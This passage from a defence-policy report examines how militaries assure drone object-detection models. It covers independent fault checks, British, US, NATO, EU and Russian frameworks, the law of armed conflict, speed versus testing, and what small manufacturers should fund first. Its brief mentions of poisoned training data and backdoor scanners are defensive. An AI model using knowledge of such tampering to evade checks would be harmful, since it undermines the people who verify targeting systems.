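In the third row, 50 of every 1,000 faults are hidden from all three checks. Each check also misses 50 of the other 950, or about 5.3%. The chance that all three miss any given one of those 950 is 0.053³, or about 0.015%, so almost all the faults that get through are hidden ones. Each check misses 10% of faults in every row, so measuring the checks one at a time cannot show how many faults all three will miss.

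The programme can plant 200 known faults and compare which ones each check misses. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of faults would both miss about two of the 200. If they both miss the same 12, they probably share a weakness. Someone outside the contractor has to choose the faults, or the planted set will leave out the same kinds of fault that the contractor's checks miss.

At least one check also needs to take its correct answers from a different source. The test authority can park its own trucks and trailers at recorded places in the snow and fly over them, so that the correct class comes from the vehicle register rather than a labeller. That test doesn't cover enemy vehicles, but it would expose the mistake about the trailer. Checks can also lose their independence if they share a pretrained model or an administrator, or if a manager's promotion depends on the delivery date.

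### How countries and alliances divide the duties

Britain has the most detailed public rules of those compared here. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It explicitly covers software that recognises objects for reconnaissance. Each major organisation within the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and the risk that remains after safeguards determines who approves a project. The organisation can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to a defence-wide committee, and severe or critical ones go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers.

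Staff must keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification, record where all data came from, and test a retrained model for both old and new behaviour. They must halt a system that presents unacceptable risks. Some safeguards are only recommended, such as collecting verification data separately from training data to prevent leakage. The ministry calls the rules an "aiming point" and allows exceptions after a risk assessment. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* adds that the duty to monitor performance has not yet become concrete contract terms, so it may not bind suppliers. The ministry promised to review the rules at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026.

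JSP 936 also requires a model trained on classified footage to be classified at least as highly as the footage. The NSA gives similar advice, and both are hard to follow on an aircraft that the enemy may recover.

The main binding US policy on autonomy in weapon systems is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). It requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Staff must also test the hardware and software of the systems it covers and train their operators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to the reconnaissance drone, even if commanders used the drone's reports to help plan a strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system, which could close this gap.

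In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the department does not appear to have published a new version by early December. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a separate instruction, in force since 8 September, requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. This requirement clearly covers AI that writes code, but perhaps not the images used to train a detector.

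Much of the rest of US policy is advice, including the tailoring guide and a 2021 memo with six tenets of responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain this. The office that helps teach the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

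US testing could also become less independent. A Senate bill would create a robotics command with its own budget and operational test authority (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). The Pentagon is already planning a similar Autonomous Warfare Command and wants it to reach initial operation by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A command that needs drones quickly and also tests them has a reason to pass them, so its testers should answer to someone outside it.

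NATO's members make these decisions themselves. When Britain issued its rules in 2024, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard, which could help allies trust one another's systems. Britain nevertheless requires its own responsible officer to check AI from abroad.

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is a white paper by a largely volunteer group from industry, universities and some defence ministries. It places no obligation on member states, but it usefully separates the roles of data provider, developer, evaluator and auditor. The group also notes that a military supplier usually transfers the risk formally to the state, so the buyer needs its evidence before that transfer. The EU's AI Act imposes no obligation here either, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

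TASS's *Russia works to ensure information security of AI-equipped arms*, apparently from February 2025, quotes a General Staff official who said that Russia's defence ministry was drafting information-security requirements for every stage of a weapon's life. The article names no responsible office and gives no deadline. The unencrypted computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone suggests that such requirements either did not exist by July 2026 or were not applied to that project.

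| Framework | Status in December 2026 | Who could stop the winter model |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding on the department; update apparently overdue | Nobody under this directive, because the drone is unarmed |
| US tailoring guide | Advice | The authorising official, on security grounds |
| British JSP 936 | Binding on the ministry, with exceptions | Whoever the organisation appoints; the rules name no post |
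| NATO certification standard | In development when last described in 2024 | National authorities |
| European Defence Agency white paper | Advice | National authorities |
| Russian requirements | Research | Unknown |

### Duties under the law of armed conflict

Regardless of a ministry's own rules, the law of armed conflict requires commanders to attack only military objectives and to do everything feasible to verify that a target is one. It also prohibits attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. At the 48% precision in the earlier example, more than half the boxes drawn on the screen are wrong, so a box is poor verification. Commanders therefore need the test results for the place and season in which they are operating, and the date when someone last confirmed each map entry.

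States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, including Britain, must also determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. The protocol does not specify when retraining makes a weapon new. A sensible programme would repeat the review if a new version recognises different classes, works in different conditions or leaves less to the operator. The winter model meets the second of these criteria. Britain requires legal advice at the start of every AI project and at relevant stages afterwards, even if the owner argues that this drone needs no weapons review because it carries no weapon.

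The Pentagon wants legal reviews of counter-drone weapons finished within 10 days after the required information arrives, according to ExecutiveGov. Having a complete record ready would help the lawyers start sooner.

The US and UK governments divide responsibility differently. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said responsibility for lawful use rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". The UK Ministry of Defence holds that not only the operator is responsible, and wants named people to answer for matters such as whether training data is correct. The British approach suits a detector better, since an operator cannot discover during a flight that someone mislabelled pickup trucks a year earlier. The commander must still verify a target even when someone else is responsible for the data.

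### Old weaknesses or new ones?

The Atlantic Council argues that military AI creates no fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, but that the consequences change once forces depend on AI to see and decide. The Council considers people the most vulnerable element, because they fall for phishing, have biases and may lose skills they hand over to machines. These conclusions come from interviews, a workshop and imagined scenarios, so they are expert judgement rather than measurements.

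This view supports using familiar controls in a drone programme, such as protected passwords, signed files and separation of duties. The programme still needs newer tests to find sabotage in a trained model.

RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study by its European branch for the British foreign ministry, addresses a different gap. Research on the strategic effects of military AI has concentrated on systems that work and paid little attention to how an attack on them could undermine stability between states. Such an attack could affect a state's credibility, its trust in its own systems and its ability to identify who was responsible.

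The two positions are compatible, since an old method of attack can have neglected consequences, but they differ in emphasis. The Atlantic Council expects physical damage and casualties to drive escalation, whether or not AI was involved. When participants in its workshop ranked responses to an imagined AI-enabled drone attack in the Baltic region, most preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare. RAND puts more weight on the disruption itself. For example, if a drone strikes across a border, its owner may have only hours to find out whether it malfunctioned or someone tampered with it. A shared record could quickly show whether the aircraft carried the approved model, but it could not rule out poisoned training data as quickly.

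### Speed and assurance

The US Navy's July 2026 strategy says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in GovCIO Media's *Navy CTO*). Imperfect alignment means that an AI system does not behave entirely as its owners intend. The position comes from the Pentagon's wider AI strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The Navy also plans an AI War Council to pre-authorise wartime changes to data sharing, classification and AI deployment. DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) gives the deadline as the end of the first quarter of fiscal 2027, in December 2026.

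Delay does put people in danger. While a programme tests its winter model, soldiers may have to scout on foot, or crews may keep using a detector that misses repainted vehicles. Approval on paper is weak evidence that a system performs well. According to MeriTalk, the leaders of the Pentagon's drone project promise that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper".

Critics worry that faster approval will remove safeguards. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any new weapons policy that shortens testing or restricts commanders' judgement. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from Senators Coons and Reed (2026), would make review and verification legal requirements. The Government Accountability Office sees less conflict between speed and testing. It made 13 recommendations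 on testing in December 2025, partly to help troops get weapons sooner, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

A small team could finish the checks for the winter model in a week, though collecting enough flights over snow could take much longer. At the rates in the civilian pedestrian study, two people who each checked the same 1,000 class names, at 38 seconds per name, would need about 21 hours in total. Carefully labelling the 900 test vehicles, at 125 seconds each, would take about 31 hours. If the team skipped the test to save a few days, commanders would not learn that the model fails in villages.

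Advance authorisation makes sense for narrow changes, such as a retrained model that covers the same classes and conditions and has passed the standard tests. It should not let anyone waive the tests. The Navy should also measure false reports alongside its main measure, the average time from collecting data to achieving a military effect, because a quick response to a wrong report would improve that average.

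The Pentagon's counter-drone memo contains a better way to save time. Each approval step gets an owner, a deadline and a route for appeals, and one service can use another's test results. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Programmes should require the same for approvals, because otherwise approving a request will always take less work than rejecting it. Britain also wants faster adoption, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) includes a plan to work with the country's AI Security Institute to explore ways to evaluate any supplier's model rapidly.

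### What a small manufacturer should fund first

A company that sells guidance modules for $50 to $100 cannot afford a large security department. It should start with a release system that signs each model, records the data and code used to build it, and lists which customers have it. One engineer could probably set this up in a week or two with free tools. The company also needs a spare signing key and someone who can withdraw a version at any hour. The release system comes first because it helps with every kind of fault, and because a test result is of little use unless the company knows which model was tested.

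The next priority is a set of test images from new places. To support a false-flag limit of 1%, the set needs at least 300 independent civilian vehicles, which take about 10 hours to label. A limit of 0.1% needs at least 3,000 vehicles and about 104 hours of labelling. The flights will probably cost more than the labelling.

After that, the company should pay for the 21-hour check of 1,000 training labels. This check and the work on the 3,000 test vehicles take about 125 hours in total, or 7.5 minutes per module if the company sells 1,000 modules. An autopilot such as PX4 already includes a basic check on satellite readings, so if the module also navigates, the company should spend the money on testing that check's settings in flight.

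The company can add backdoor scanners and voting models later, because accidental labelling errors are common and a scanner may miss attacks that its makers did not anticipate. If the company cannot trace a pretrained model's origin, switching to one with a known origin is probably cheaper than trying to prove that the first has not been tampered with.

Buyers may soon ask for these records anyway. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the assurance and accountability themes of Trump's June memorandum to become contract requirements. In Britain, the law firm Burges Salmon says a handbook from the Defence AI Centre indicates what evidence the Ministry of Defence expects from suppliers.

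A company of ten people may be short of money and may also have nobody independent of the developers to test its models. In that case, the buyer can hold the test images and run the acceptance test. If the buyer lacks the staff, two small companies could test each other's models under a confidentiality agreement, provided they do not compete for the same contract or use the same labelling contractor.
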